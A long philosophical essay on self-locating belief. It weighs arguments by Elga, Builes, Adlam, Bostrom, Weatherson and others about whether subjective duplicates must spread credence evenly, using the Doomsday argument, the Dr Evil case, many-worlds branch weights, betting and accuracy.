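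Adlam lists the Doomsday argument among the predictions that rest on pure self-locating credences. This looks wrong by Adlam's own definition, because humans are not subjective duplicates. Nobody else has your memories, and a historian could pick you out by your parents and date of birth. Your birth has a causal history, as the driver's position does. You know roughly how many people were born before you. You don't know how many will be born after you, but that is an ordinary fact about the world.

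The self-locating part is the figure of one in 200 trillion, the credence you would give to having your number if you knew the total but not the number. Bostrom admits in *The Doomsday Argument* that, to persuade a doubter, a supporter would have to describe a situation in which you have no evidence about your number but otherwise know what you know now. He isn't sure that anybody can. He tries supposing that ours is one of a million intelligent species, so that you can't tell where you come in the order of all observers. But you would still know that you were roughly the 60 billionth human, so you could refuse to spread your credence evenly over positions within the species.

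In his reply to Sowers, Bostrom also uses an "amnesia chamber", where you temporarily forget anything that would reveal your number. Whether your uncertainty there is pure depends on who else goes in. If you are the only person who ever does, "the person in the amnesia chamber" refers only to you, and your number depends on when somebody builds the chamber and whom they put in it. Nobody could have built one in the Stone Age, so the early numbers are very unlikely. Your uncertainty is therefore superficial, and spreading your probability evenly over all humans would be a poor guess about the process that put you there.

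Suppose instead that every human who ever lives spends an hour in such a chamber, with exactly the same experiences. For that hour they are all subjective duplicates, and Adlam's definition applies within each hypothesis about the total number of humans. Bostrom describes a smaller version, in which a machine creates either ten people or a hundred, depending on a coin toss. It creates one person a day, each in a numbered cell. Each person spends the morning not knowing their cell number, learns it at noon and dies that night. If self-sampling is right, a person who learns at noon that they are in one of the first ten cells should think it ten times as likely that there are ten people as that there are a hundred.

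Let *q* be your credence that you are among the first 200 billion, supposing that the total is 200 trillion. If the total is 200 billion, you are certain to be among them. Learning that you are among them therefore multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1/*q*. Self-sampling spreads your credence evenly, so *q* is 1/1,000 and the odds become 1,000 to 1. If *q* were 1/2, the odds would be only 2 to 1.

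Sowers's argument amounts to setting *q* to 1, which removes the effect. Bostrom answers that a person in the amnesia chamber can't reasonably rule out being one of the later humans. Finding that she was one would prove the larger total, so finding that she isn't must be some evidence for the smaller one. This is a good argument that *q* should be less than 1, but not that it should be 1/1,000. To justify 1/1,000, she needs a reason to give her duplicates equal credence, and Adlam denies that there is a compelling one.

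Outside the chamber, you can use everything you know about yourself. The essay on Reducing Suffering describes Radford Neal's method for doing this. Suppose that you are the twelfth person ever born. The probability that somebody with exactly your characteristics is born twelfth is about the same whether there will be 15 people altogether or 15 million, since your parents could have met and had you however many people were to follow. Your birth is then equally probable on both hypotheses, and your credence in each stays at 1/2. Your knowledge of nuclear weapons or asteroids may change it, but that is ordinary evidence about how long humanity will last. The essay also quotes Robin Hanson, who points out that the usual estimates of our chances of extinction already imply that we come earlier than a random human would.

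*Solving the Doomsday argument*, an essay on how different anthropic rules treat the argument, suggests imagining that the universe runs many times, with half of the runs ending with 200 billion humans and half with 200 trillion. If you look up person number 100 billion in every run, half of the people you find will be in the smaller runs. If you instead pick a run at random, then a random person from that run, and keep only those who are number 100 billion, you will keep 1,000 people from smaller runs for every one from a larger run. Both counts are correct, as both counts of drivers were. The driver could choose between hers by asking how she came to be wondering about her lane. If you ask how you came to be wondering about your number, the answer goes back to your parents and your birth, which is equally likely under either total.

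So Adlam's distinction still holds, but the Doomsday argument falls partly on each side of it. Someone who might be any human in history would have pure self-locating uncertainty, and could reach odds of 1,000 to 1 by giving equal credence to being each of them. Supporters of the argument apply those odds to people who know when they were born.

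## Arguments for giving duplicates equal credence

The odds of 1,000 to 1 in the amnesia chamber depend on everyone there giving equal credence to every position in the birth order. When two duplicates lie in two beds, a credence of 1/2 for each bed seems obvious, but it is harder to say why anyone should be required to adopt it. In 2004, Elga tried to derive equal credence from what people already believe about coins.

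### Dr Evil reads a message

Dr Evil is in an impregnable battle station on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. Its members have built a replica of his station on Earth and put a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate, Dup, has the same experiences as Dr Evil at every moment and is now reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, they will treat him well, but otherwise they will torture him.

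Elga argues that Dr Evil can't settle who he is by appealing to his memories. People should normally trust their memories, but not when they know that someone else has the same memories and is wrong about whose they are. Dr Evil can still treat his memories as an accurate record of Dr Evil's childhood, but he can't use them to show that the childhood was his. Similarly, O'Leary can't conclude in the trunk of his car that it is 1:00 just because he remembers no earlier waking.

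This gives him reason to be unsure, but he could be unsure and still 99% confident that he is on the moon. Elga argues that his credence should be exactly 1/2, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Elga was somewhat uneasy with this conclusion. If it is right, Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. When he read the message, he would have thought he was probably one of those brains. The philosophers could have answered with thousands of brains of their own, and Dr Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth would have depended on who made more.

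### A coin with a 10% chance of heads

Elga argues for the figure of 1/2 using the case of a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him, and in the morning both men wake with matching experiences. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss doesn't affect the copying, and both men wake however it lands. Al knows all this before he goes to bed.

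When he wakes, he has four centred worlds to consider, since the coin may have landed heads or tails and he may be Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about what his credences should be.

1. His credence in heads should be 0.1. He knew the chance the night before and has learned nothing about the coin since.
2. Supposing that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 0.1, because the coin had nothing to do with the copying.
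3. Supposing that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 0.1.

Elga admits that the third claim is controversial, and defends it with a version of the case called Coma, in which the researchers let only one man wake in the morning. They wake Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, and they put the other man into a coma. Whoever wakes knows the plan, so he knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This is the supposition in the third claim.

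Elga says that the man who wakes should keep his credence in heads at 0.1, because he knew all along that someone would wake up feeling exactly like this. He shouldn't conclude from his memories of being Al that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate would draw the same conclusion, and the duplicate is the one who wakes nine times out of ten.

The rest is algebra. Let *a* be his credence that he is Al on the morning when both men wake. By the first two claims, *a* is the same whether the coin landed heads or tails. His credence in "heads, and I am Al" is therefore 0.1*a*, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim then says that

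$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1.$$

Multiplying out gives $a = 0.1a + 0.9 - 0.9a$, so $1.8a = 0.9$ and $a = 1/2$.

The same formula gives the consequences of choosing another value. Suppose he trusts his memories enough to set *a* at 0.9. The left-hand side becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 1/2. If he carries this over to Coma, he will be 50% sure that the coin landed heads, although he knows that it had only a 10% chance of doing so. If he sets *a* at 0.99, he will be about 92% sure. If he instead sets *a* at 0.1, his credence in heads will drop to about 1%.

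### What the man who wakes alone should think

The derivation's two weak points are the credence of 0.1 in Coma and the step from Coma, where one man wakes, to the morning when both do. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, and Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the step but reject the credence of 0.1. Adlam objects to the step.

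Azhar and colleagues argue that the man who wakes has both lost and gained something that bears on the coin. He is no longer certain that he is Al, and he has learned that his identity now depends on the toss. If he starts out almost certain that he is Al, he should become more confident in heads. His credence in heads stays at 0.1 only if he started with *a* = 1/2. Any other starting value also comes out unchanged at the end, so they conclude that Elga's reasoning is circular. They still think that 1/2 is a reasonable credence for someone with no evidence either way, and that Dr Evil should surrender, but they deny that he can deduce it.

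Their calculation is correct, but the argument is circular only if the sole reason to believe in the 0.1 is a prior belief in equal credence. I think we can find another reason by comparing the man who wakes with a nurse. Suppose she watches the two sleeping men and sees one wake, without knowing which. She was sure that exactly one would, so her credence in heads stays at 0.1. The man who wakes knows what she knows. He also remembers being Al, but she knows that whoever woke would remember that.

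The researchers' records would support her. If they repeat the experiment with a hundred different men, the coin will land heads about ten times, so about ten of the people who wake will be originals and ninety will be duplicates. If each of them were 50% sure of heads, they would be badly wrong, as the list of tosses would show. The test is ordinary because "the man who woke in that ward" picks out one person and leaves open whether he is the original. So the credence of 0.1 in heads has support that doesn't depend on equal credence, and this objection doesn't defeat the derivation.

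Weatherson objects more generally that an indifference principle treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of a roulette wheel. A roulette player knows enough about the wheel to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody knows enough to do that for the price of copper in twenty years, an example Weatherson takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Weatherson calls the first kind of proposition risky and the second uncertain. On this view, O'Leary has no good reason to give any exact probability to its being one o'clock, and a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, better describes his state of mind.

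On this view, the coin in Coma becomes uncertain when the man wakes, even though it was merely risky the night before. Weatherson compares it with a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. His neighbour Jane knows this, but knows nothing about horses. She then hears a party next door and learns that Mack has won. Her credence that the die landed on two had been exactly 1/6, but she now knows that it landed on two if and only if the second horse won. Since she has no idea how good that horse is, her credence about the die becomes as vague as her credence about the horse.

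That seems right about Jane, but the party is news to her. Mack could easily have lost, and from his win she can conclude that the die matched the race. In Coma, somebody with Al's memories was going to wake however the coin landed. The race would be similar only if there were going to be a party next door whatever the die and the horses did, and then Jane would learn nothing about the die from hearing one.

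Weatherson also points out that the man who wakes will see certain colours, feel certain aches and have certain passing thoughts, and can't be sure that these are unrelated to which man he is. But the set-up guarantees that either man would have had the same experiences. If only the duplicate woke with a headache, the headache would be ordinary evidence, like the sore eyes of the woman with dyed hair.

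Ranges also have an awkward consequence for the coin. If the man's credence that he is Al runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula gives him a credence in heads that runs from about 3% to 31%. If it runs from 0 to 1, so does his credence in heads. He would then go to bed knowing that the chance of heads was 10% and that whoever woke would have no opinion about how the coin had landed, while the nurse at the bedside would still put heads at 10%.

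### From one waking to two

Adlam agrees that Coma has a right answer. The man who wakes there has superficial uncertainty, because he is Al in the world where the coin landed heads and the duplicate in the world where it landed tails. On the morning when both men wake, each of those worlds contains two centres, Al and the duplicate, so part of their uncertainty is pure. Elga's third claim is about that morning, but his evidence for it comes from Coma.

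Elga gets from one to the other by assuming that your credence in heads *supposing* some information equals the credence you should have after *learning* it. Adlam points out that this is an interpretation of conditional probability, which is defined only as the fraction in the formula above. The value of that fraction depends on *a*, so if rationality doesn't fix *a*, it doesn't fix the fraction either. But rationality does fix the credence of the man who wakes in Coma, so the conditional credence and the credence after learning can't always be equal.

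As a refutation this would beg the question, because it assumes that nothing fixes *a*, which is the view Elga set out to disprove. It does show that someone who holds that view can reject Elga's conclusion without contradiction. Another version of the story, in one of Elga's footnotes, shows most clearly what they have to give up. Both men wake at seven. At five past, the researchers put one of them into a coma, choosing by the coin as before. Suppose that one of the men sets *a* at 0.9. At seven he thinks that, if he is still awake at ten past, heads is as likely as tails. If he is then still awake at ten past, on Adlam's view he should be only 10% confident in heads, so learning exactly what he had supposed leads him to a different conclusion.

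He can do this in a principled way by following Adlam's method of setting credences in worlds first. Being awake at ten past rules out one centre in the heads world and one in the tails world. It rules out neither world, so his credence in heads stays at 0.1.

The lack of an agreed rule for updating self-locating beliefs makes this consequence easier to accept. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, describe the general problem as very difficult and still in dispute. The usual rule already needs supplementing to handle the passage of time, since a person who is certain that it is noon must later become certain that it is one o'clock, and she can't do that by ruling out possibilities. But the passage of time doesn't cause the trouble for the man in the ward, because Elga can shorten the delay from five minutes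 to thirty seconds or remove it entirely. The man has found out which of his possibilities are false, and the usual rule looks safest in that kind of case.

Elga's derivation works for anyone who updates in the usual way, because any value other than 1/2 would lead them to a mistaken opinion about a coin. It does not work against someone who doesn't let news about which duplicate they are affect their beliefs about the world. Adlam suggests reading the argument as a description of how people like us find it natural to reason in an unfamiliar case. That understates the argument's force, because the alternative requires us to give up a rule that works well everywhere else. But the argument doesn't show that giving up the rule is irrational.

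### No reason to prefer either room

Builes defends equal credence for his two duplicates in rooms R1 and R2 without appealing to coin tosses. He says that when two hypotheses both fit the evidence, one may be more credible because of a known chance, as with dice, or because it is simpler or explains more. But "I am in R1" and "I am in R2" agree on every fact about the world, so neither can be the simpler theory of it.

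Builes argues that a location's simplicity gives you no extra reason to think you are there, even if it is, say, the first room in a long corridor. Somebody occupies each location anyway. If you are not in the simpler room, your duplicate is, and a world where he is there is no more complicated than a world where you are.

This is a convincing argument that nobody can have a reason to favour R1. A person with a credence of 0.281 in R1 has chosen the number arbitrarily. Adlam accepts this, but suggests that rationality may require no particular credence in such a case. When we give the faces of a die equal credence, we think that anything that could have favoured one face, such as a weight inside the die, is absent or cancels out. The two rooms are different because no reason of any kind could favour either.

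As Weatherson's ranges show, treating the rooms alike doesn't by itself lead to 1/2, because a man could give each room the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Builes objects that choosing such a range is as arbitrary as choosing 0.281, and that the only non-arbitrary range is from 0 to 1. On the usual way of comparing ranges, someone with that range for R1 would not even be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is in R1. This is a good reason to prefer 1/2 to a range, but it has less force against Adlam, who doesn't think a credence about duplicates has to be non-arbitrary.

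Builes's other argument is about disagreement. Suppose you are 90% confident that you are in R1, and someone is about to torture the person in R2. You think that you are probably safe and that your duplicate will probably suffer. Your duplicate has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so he thinks that he is probably safe and that you will probably suffer. You both know this. Builes finds it strange that two equally well-informed people should be forced to disagree about who will be tortured. If both had a credence of 1/2, they would agree that each was equally likely to be the victim.

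Adlam replies that such a disagreement is a sign of irrationality only if there is a single correct credence for people with that evidence. If duplicates are free to choose, their choices may conflict without either being at fault. This reply is consistent, but the resulting disagreement is odd. Two historians who disagree about a document can each give reasons for their own reading, but you know that your duplicate reached his conclusion by exactly the same steps as you, and that one of you must be in the wrong room, and you can't say why it should be him. This counts against unequal credences, and Builes claims little more than that.

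Adlam credits a further argument to the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. If you might be any of a thousand observers and none of them is a simulation, you can be certain that you are not one. If we then change one observer into a simulation and leave the other 999 as they were, the situation has hardly changed, so surely you should still be almost certain that you are not a simulation. We could go on changing observers one at a time, and expect your credence that you are a simulation to follow the proportion of observers who are.

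Adlam answers that your certainty in the original case can rest on the claim that nobody with experiences like yours is a simulation. A single simulated duplicate makes that claim false, so your credence can change suddenly when the number of simulated duplicates goes from zero to one. This blocks the argument, but Adlam must also accept that a person who knows she has 999 ordinary duplicates and one simulated one could rationally be 99% confident that she is the simulation. Many people would doubt Adlam's view rather than accept this.

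Some defenders of equal credence appeal instead to the bets that duplicates should accept, which depends on whose winnings we decide to count.

### Needles, dice and what to count

Even if we grant that duplicates should spread their credence evenly, we still have to say what they should spread it evenly over. This is an old difficulty for indifference principles, and Adlam illustrates it with Buffon's needle, the problem of finding the probability that a needle dropped onto a wooden floor will cross a crack between two boards.

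Suppose we drop a needle exactly as long as the floorboards are wide, and its middle is equally likely to land anywhere. The probability that it crosses a crack equals the fraction of a board's width that it spans, which ranges from 0 when the needle is parallel to the cracks to 1 when it is at right angles to them. The overall probability of crossing is the average of this fraction, and there are two natural ways to be indifferent about it. If we treat all angles as equally likely, the average is 2/π, or about 0.64. If we treat all spans from zero to a full board's width as equally likely, the average is 0.5.

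Both ways sound neutral, but we can tell which is right by dropping the needle a thousand times. Most people who drop a needle pay no attention to its direction, so all angles come up equally often and it crosses a line between boards about 640 times. Someone who tried to lay it along the boards would get far fewer crossings. Adlam concludes that the right partition, or way of dividing up the possibilities, depends on the process that produces the outcome, and especially on its symmetries. If we don't know the process, we have to guess, as the passenger in the van did. Such guesses are often good, probably because our sense of what is natural has developed around common processes like dropping things.

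The same problem arises with a die, where no geometry is involved. A careless use of indifference treats "one" and "not one" as equally likely, which gives one a probability of 1/2, while counting faces gives 1/6. Builes uses this example to reject the general principle of indifference. He argues that Center Indifference avoids the problem because it specifies a partition into centred worlds, which are the most specific possibilities, so describing the cases differently can't produce a second answer.

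Adlam replies that naming a partition doesn't make it the right one. We could adopt a "Die Principle", under which each face of any die must get equal credence. The principle would be consistent but wrong about every loaded die. Dividing credence equally among observers also isn't the only possibility. If the duplicates had different masses, we could divide it in proportion to body mass.

Builes has the stronger argument about what the possibilities are. A heavier duplicate has more kilograms, but she isn't wondering which of her kilograms she is, so the extra ones add no new answers to the question "Which one am I?" But agreeing on the possibilities doesn't settle how much credence each deserves. We find the probabilities of a die's six faces by looking at how it was made or by throwing it, and there is no equivalent of a throw for duplicates. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), a paper on what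 observers should expect to experience, says that a physical theory may specify how many observers of each kind there are, but that the rule that turns those numbers into credences is a logically independent addition.

Builes's partition is also less familiar than "one share per person", because a centre is a person *at a time*. Suppose that two duplicates wake in the dark with no sense of how long they have been lying there. The researchers put one back to sleep after ten minutes and the other after twenty, and their experiences don't change in the meantime. If we count people, each woman should give credence 1/2 to being the one who is awake for twenty minutes. If we count moments, second by second, she should give it 2/3. The driver in the traffic jam had a way to choose between the same two figures, but the duplicates can't appeal to how they came to be one woman at one moment.

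With infinitely many duplicates, the principle gives conflicting answers even though its partition is fixed. Weatherson imagines that Dr Evil has made infinitely many immortal copies of a woman called Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years. He writes each copy's serial number, starting from 0, on her left leg, and the number of times he has wiped her memory on her right leg. She can't see either number. How likely is it that the left number is at least as large as the right?

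If the left number is 57, only 58 of the possible right numbers, from 0 to 57, are small enough, and infinitely many are too large, so equal credence makes the probability 0. The same holds for any left number. But if the right number is 68, only 68 possible left numbers are too small, and infinitely many are large enough, so the probability is 1. She therefore becomes certain of opposite conclusions depending on which leg she thinks about.

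Builes's finite version of the principle avoids Morgan's problem, but Weatherson's last case shows that a difficulty remains. Dr Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was on entering the room, and tell them the same story. He will roll once for both duplicates, and if he doesn't torture them he will make two duplicates of each, and so on until a six comes up. The number of duplicates will be finite unless a six never comes up, which has probability 0.

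If the total is one, the only Odysseus suffers. If it is three, two suffer, and if it is seven, four do. More than half suffer on every possible total, so by equal credence each should think it more likely than not that he will be tortured. But each is also waiting for the roll of a fair die, which gives him a one in six chance of being tortured. The conflict comes from the possibility of ever larger groups, which a restriction to finite worlds doesn't rule out. It doesn't arise for two men in two beds, but a principle that looks obvious for two people can't be extended to every number of them without giving up something else that looks obvious.

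### Copies of unequal weight

Defenders of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics have a practical reason to reject giving each observer an equal share of credence. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs on its own branch of reality, each with its own copy of the experimenter. The branches have different weights, which match the probabilities given by the Born rule, the part of quantum theory that connects its mathematics to laboratory observations.

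In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every result of a measurement occurs, so it is unclear what the probabilities of the results are about. One popular answer is self-location. After the measurement, but before she looks at the result, each copy of the observer can wonder which branch she is on. If she divides her credence equally among the copies, she will give 1/2 to each of two branches, even if one has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Experiments agree with the weights, so, as *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) observes, this mismatch could refute the interpretation.

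Sebens and Carroll give an example in which counting copies also seems unreasonable in itself. Alice measures a particle that has equal weights for "up" and "down", and doesn't look at the result. There are now two copies of her, so by counting she gives "down" a credence of 1/2. On the "up" branch, her colleague Bob then measures a different particle, which splits that branch in two. Only one of the three copies of Alice is now on a "down" branch, so her credence in "down" must fall to 1/3, even though nothing has happened to her, her particle or her detector. The Born rule gives 1/2 throughout.

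Sebens and Carroll replace equal shares with the Epistemic Separability Principle. Under this principle, your credence about which of several identical observers you are shouldn't depend on what is happening elsewhere, provided that there are no further copies of you there. This can lead to unequal credences. Suppose Alice has measured a spin but hasn't seen the result, and the "up" branch has a weight of 2/3 and the "down" branch 1/3. If extra displays nearby split the "up" branch into two, each with a weight of 1/3, there are three branches of equal weight. By comparing different arrangements of the displays, Sebens and Carroll argue that each branch must get a credence of 1/3, so "up" gets 2/3 in total. The displays are only part of Alice's surroundings, so her credence in "up" should be 2/3 without them as well.

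Sebens and Carroll think their principle explains why Dr Evil is treated differently. For ordinary duplicates, they strengthen it so that the location of each duplicate's surroundings doesn't matter either. The two battle stations are exactly alike inside, so we could swap them without changing the situation, and each man should therefore have a credence of 1/2 that he is on the moon. The argument is neat, but a man who thinks he is probably on the moon believes that location does matter, and they simply assume otherwise when they strengthen the principle.

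Elga relied on a similar idea when he said that a coin toss with no effect on the copying should make no difference to Al's credence about who he is. This is consistent with giving each of Al's duplicates equal credence, but the two ideas conflict in the case of Alice and Bob, where an event elsewhere changes the number of copies without affecting any of them. So anyone who finds both ideas obvious would have to give one up if the many-worlds interpretation were true.

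Builes replies that fewer than 20% of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards the interpretation, and that its defenders disagree about how it bears on his principle. One proposal, which Sebens and Carroll attribute to Wilson, is to count each branch as a separate possible world. Center Indifference would then not apply across branches, since it applies only within one possible world. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) keeps the principle's name but applies it to units of the wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes the branches.

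The proposal that Alice should use the weights has critics too. Dawid and Friederich argue that the quantum version of the separability principle isn't a general principle of reasoning and can't support the Born rule. In *Global Branching and Everettian Probability* (2025), Gao objects that when the whole world splits, the local state of a distant observer such as Bob no longer contains the weights he needs. Sebens and Carroll themselves call their derivation provisional.

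The many-worlds case is therefore only weak evidence that unequal credences are correct, but it does count against treating equal credence for each observer as indisputable. People who use the branch weights think something other than the number of observers matters, and they aren't making a reasoning error that Builes could point out. Something other than the number of observers could matter in other cases too.

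Adlam rejects both ways of counting, since no process puts a particular Alice on a particular branch. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) compares the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but there is no probability of 43% until somebody picks a marble, and even then the probability depends on how they pick. This is a serious problem for the many-worlds interpretation, which has to explain why laboratories keep recording results in the proportions that the Born rule predicts. If the theory merely allows Alice to set her credences by the weights, she is equally free to set them in some other way, and the theory no longer predicts anything about what she will see.

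## Whether bets or observations can fix the credences

Someone who thinks a fair die will land on six half the time will lose money betting against people who know better. Defenders of equal credence have looked for bets that duplicates would similarly lose money on if they divided their credence unequally. They have also argued that science would be impossible if duplicates could divide their credence as they liked.

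### Bets in a dungeon

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows this, but none can see the outside of his own cell. Bostrom thinks each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and most people he has asked agree.

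To persuade a doubter, Bostrom first counts winners. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 of them win. If they think the colours equally likely and choose by tossing coins, about 50 win. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because other rules do as well or better. A list matching each prisoner's name to the right colour would produce 100 winners, though no prisoner could pick it out from all the wrong lists. If every prisoner were *certain* that he had the majority colour, 90 would win too, but they would all bet on blue at any odds, and the ten in red cells could lose everything they had.

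Bostrom's better argument is about betting odds. Suppose every prisoner has a credence of 0.8 in blue. A bookmaker offers each of them 80p in return for a promise to pay £1 if his cell is blue. They all accept, because the price looks fair to them, and the bookmaker pays out £80 and collects £90. If every prisoner has a credence of 0.95, the bookmaker instead sells each of them the same promise for 95p, so he collects £95 and pays out £90. He can find a price that guarantees him a profit unless they all have a credence of 0.9.

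The arithmetic is right, but the loss falls on the prisoners as a group. In the first case, each of the ninety in blue cells loses 20p and each of the ten in red cells gains 80p. No individual prisoner is certain to lose, and the bookmaker is certain to win only because he trades with all hundred.

Bostrom quotes a similar case from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others each receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald and don't know which of the two centuries you live in. If everybody with an emerald bet on the earlier century, there would be five thousand losers and three winners, so Leslie thinks it is sensible to bet on the later one. If you gave equal credence to being each of the people with an emerald, you would be 99.94% confident that you live in the later century.

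Neither case is pure as originally described. Harry Smith knows his name, so he can ask whether Harry Smith's cell is red, and an outsider can ask the same question. Bostrom deliberately leaves open how the prisoners got there. They may have drawn lots, or chosen cells before a wheel of fortune decided the colours, or sat in their cells since the beginning of the universe. He thinks 90% is right in every case, provided they have no clue to the colour of their own cell. For Harry Smith, then, the 90% is a guess about an unknown process, like the van passenger's 2/3, and a series of dungeons could show that it is a bad guess. To get a pure case, we have to fill the cells with a hundred exact duplicates and tell them everything about the dungeon. The betting argument then has to justify the 90% by itself.

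### Whose winnings count

Adlam asks why a prisoner should care about the total winnings of all hundred, since most people who bet want to win money for themselves. A defender could answer that duplicates think alike, so they will all adopt the same strategy, and even if they choose at random they will use the same probabilities. No duplicate can design a strategy that favours her over the others, so she may as well aim for the highest total.

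But a total can weight some people's winnings more than others'. Adlam describes a woman who goes to sleep in a laboratory, where technicians make five copies of her and destroy the original. They keep the copies in a coma for a year, give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different body masses. When the copies wake, each has to bet on her own number before she can notice how heavy she is, and all five will make the same bet.

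If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, because two of the five have that number. But they may care more about the heavier copies. Adlam takes this idea from the philosopher David Albert, who imagined someone in the many-worlds interpretation caring more about her heavier successors because she thought more is better. If mass is proportional to food, one woman has 10 of the copies' 18 units of mass.

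| All five bet on | Share of copies that win | Share of body mass that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/18 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2/18 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/18 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 10/18 |

Copies who count by mass should therefore bet on 10.

Adlam generalises this. Let $W_S(i)$ be what copy *i* wins if everybody follows strategy *S*, and let $c_i$ be the weight that the copies give to her winnings. They want the strategy with the highest value of

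$$G = \sum_i c_i\, W_S(i).$$

Someone with credences $p_i$ who simply wants to win money will choose the strategy with the highest expected winnings, $\sum_i p_i W_S(i)$. The two sums put every strategy in the same order if

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

because dividing all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy comes out on top. So copies who care equally about one another will bet as if each had a credence of 1/5 in being any particular copy. Copies who care in proportion to mass will bet as if each were 10/18 sure of being the heaviest. Any weights will do as long as none is negative. With negative weights, the copies would accept bets on which all of them were certain to lose.

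Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, a credence about which duplicate you are is a "caring measure", a term from Greaves's work on the many-worlds interpretation. It measures how much you value each duplicate's winnings. Rationality can guide you in getting what you want, but it doesn't determine how much to care about each of your duplicates, so it can't determine which credences to have. According to Adlam, the same holds when the duplicates are one person at different times, since that person may care more about some of her moments than others.

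A coin is different because choosing a goal doesn't tell you how the coin will land. If you want to win as much as possible over a thousand tosses of a coin that may be bent, you still have to toss it or examine its shape to find out which credence will serve you best. The same is true if you change the goal, for example by counting early winnings more than late ones. The five copies have nothing to examine, since every repetition of the experiment would produce the same five numbers.

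Bostrom claims that a prisoner who bet repeatedly against a shrewd outsider could avoid an expected loss only by using odds of 9 to 1 on blue. Adlam replies that the same prisoner would have to be in every round. If we can follow him from one dungeon to the next, "the prisoner who was in a red cell last time" describes him, and the colour of his cell this time is an ordinary fact about the world. His credence is then superficial, like the commuter's. An exact duplicate whom nobody can follow gets only one result, and a single result can't support 0.9 over any other credence short of certainty.

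Adlam's example needs one change. The technicians give out the numbers at random, so each bed has a 2/5 chance of holding a copy with the number 1. A copy who doesn't know which bed she is in can therefore conclude that her chance of getting a 1 was 2/5, however she divides her credence among the beds. Her uncertainty is pure only if the technicians instead follow a rule she knows, such as giving the 10 to the woman on the far left.

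The random version also shows a gap in Adlam's argument. In that version a copy has good reason to be only 1/5 sure that her number is 10, but she may still bet on 10 because she wants the heaviest copy to have the money. She then bets exactly like someone who cares equally about all five copies and is 10/18 sure of being the heaviest. A bet depends on how likely you think an outcome is multiplied by how much you care about it, so an onlooker can't separate the two.

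Bets and credences can differ in other ways. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam describes seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. You are one of them, and you learn that the red-haired one will die very soon, so you bet in a way that benefits only the other six, who will live to spend the money. You are betting as if you had zero credence in having red hair. But you would surely be frightened until you found a mirror, which suggests that your credence is not zero.

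Adlam distinguishes having a credence from acting as if you had it, and argues that this distinction only makes things harder for people who think duplicates must have particular credences. That is a fair reply to Bostrom and Leslie, since a bet that can't separate credence from concern can't show that duplicates should have equal credences. But such a bet also can't show that their credences only reflect their concern.

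### Coming close to the truth

A defender of equal credence could appeal to accuracy instead of bets. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, define the inaccuracy of a credence as the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. If your credence in rain is 0.9, your inaccuracy is 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. Kierland and Monton argue that we should minimize our expected inaccuracy, and that doing so solves certain puzzles about self-locating belief.

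Suppose each of the five copies has a credence of *x* that her number is 1. The two who are right about this each have an inaccuracy of $(1-x)^2$, and the other three each have $x^2$. The total is

$$2(1-x)^2 + 3x^2,$$

which is smallest when *x* is 2/5. If we weight each copy's inaccuracy by her mass, the total becomes $2(1-x)^2 + 16x^2$, which is smallest when *x* is 1/9. Those are the same figures as in the table, so Adlam gives the same reply: to say that a credence is a good way of believing the truth, we must first say for whom.

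The reply is less convincing here. Someone might understandably want a larger successor to have more money, but it is hard to see why that successor's true beliefs would be worth more. Adlam concedes in a footnote that you may be less free to choose epistemic goals (goals concerned with truth) than practical ones, and that you may have to count the beliefs of duplicates whose fortunes don't interest you. But once you have chosen the goal, the credences follow without any experiment. An obligation to count everyone equally would have to come from a principle that we could know without evidence, and the calculation doesn't independently support such a principle.

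A duplicate might try to avoid choosing by aiming only at the accuracy of her own beliefs. To calculate her expected inaccuracy, she needs a credence *p* that her number is 1. If she adopts credence *x*, her expected inaccuracy is $p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$, which is smallest when *x* equals *p*, so she keeps the credence she started with.

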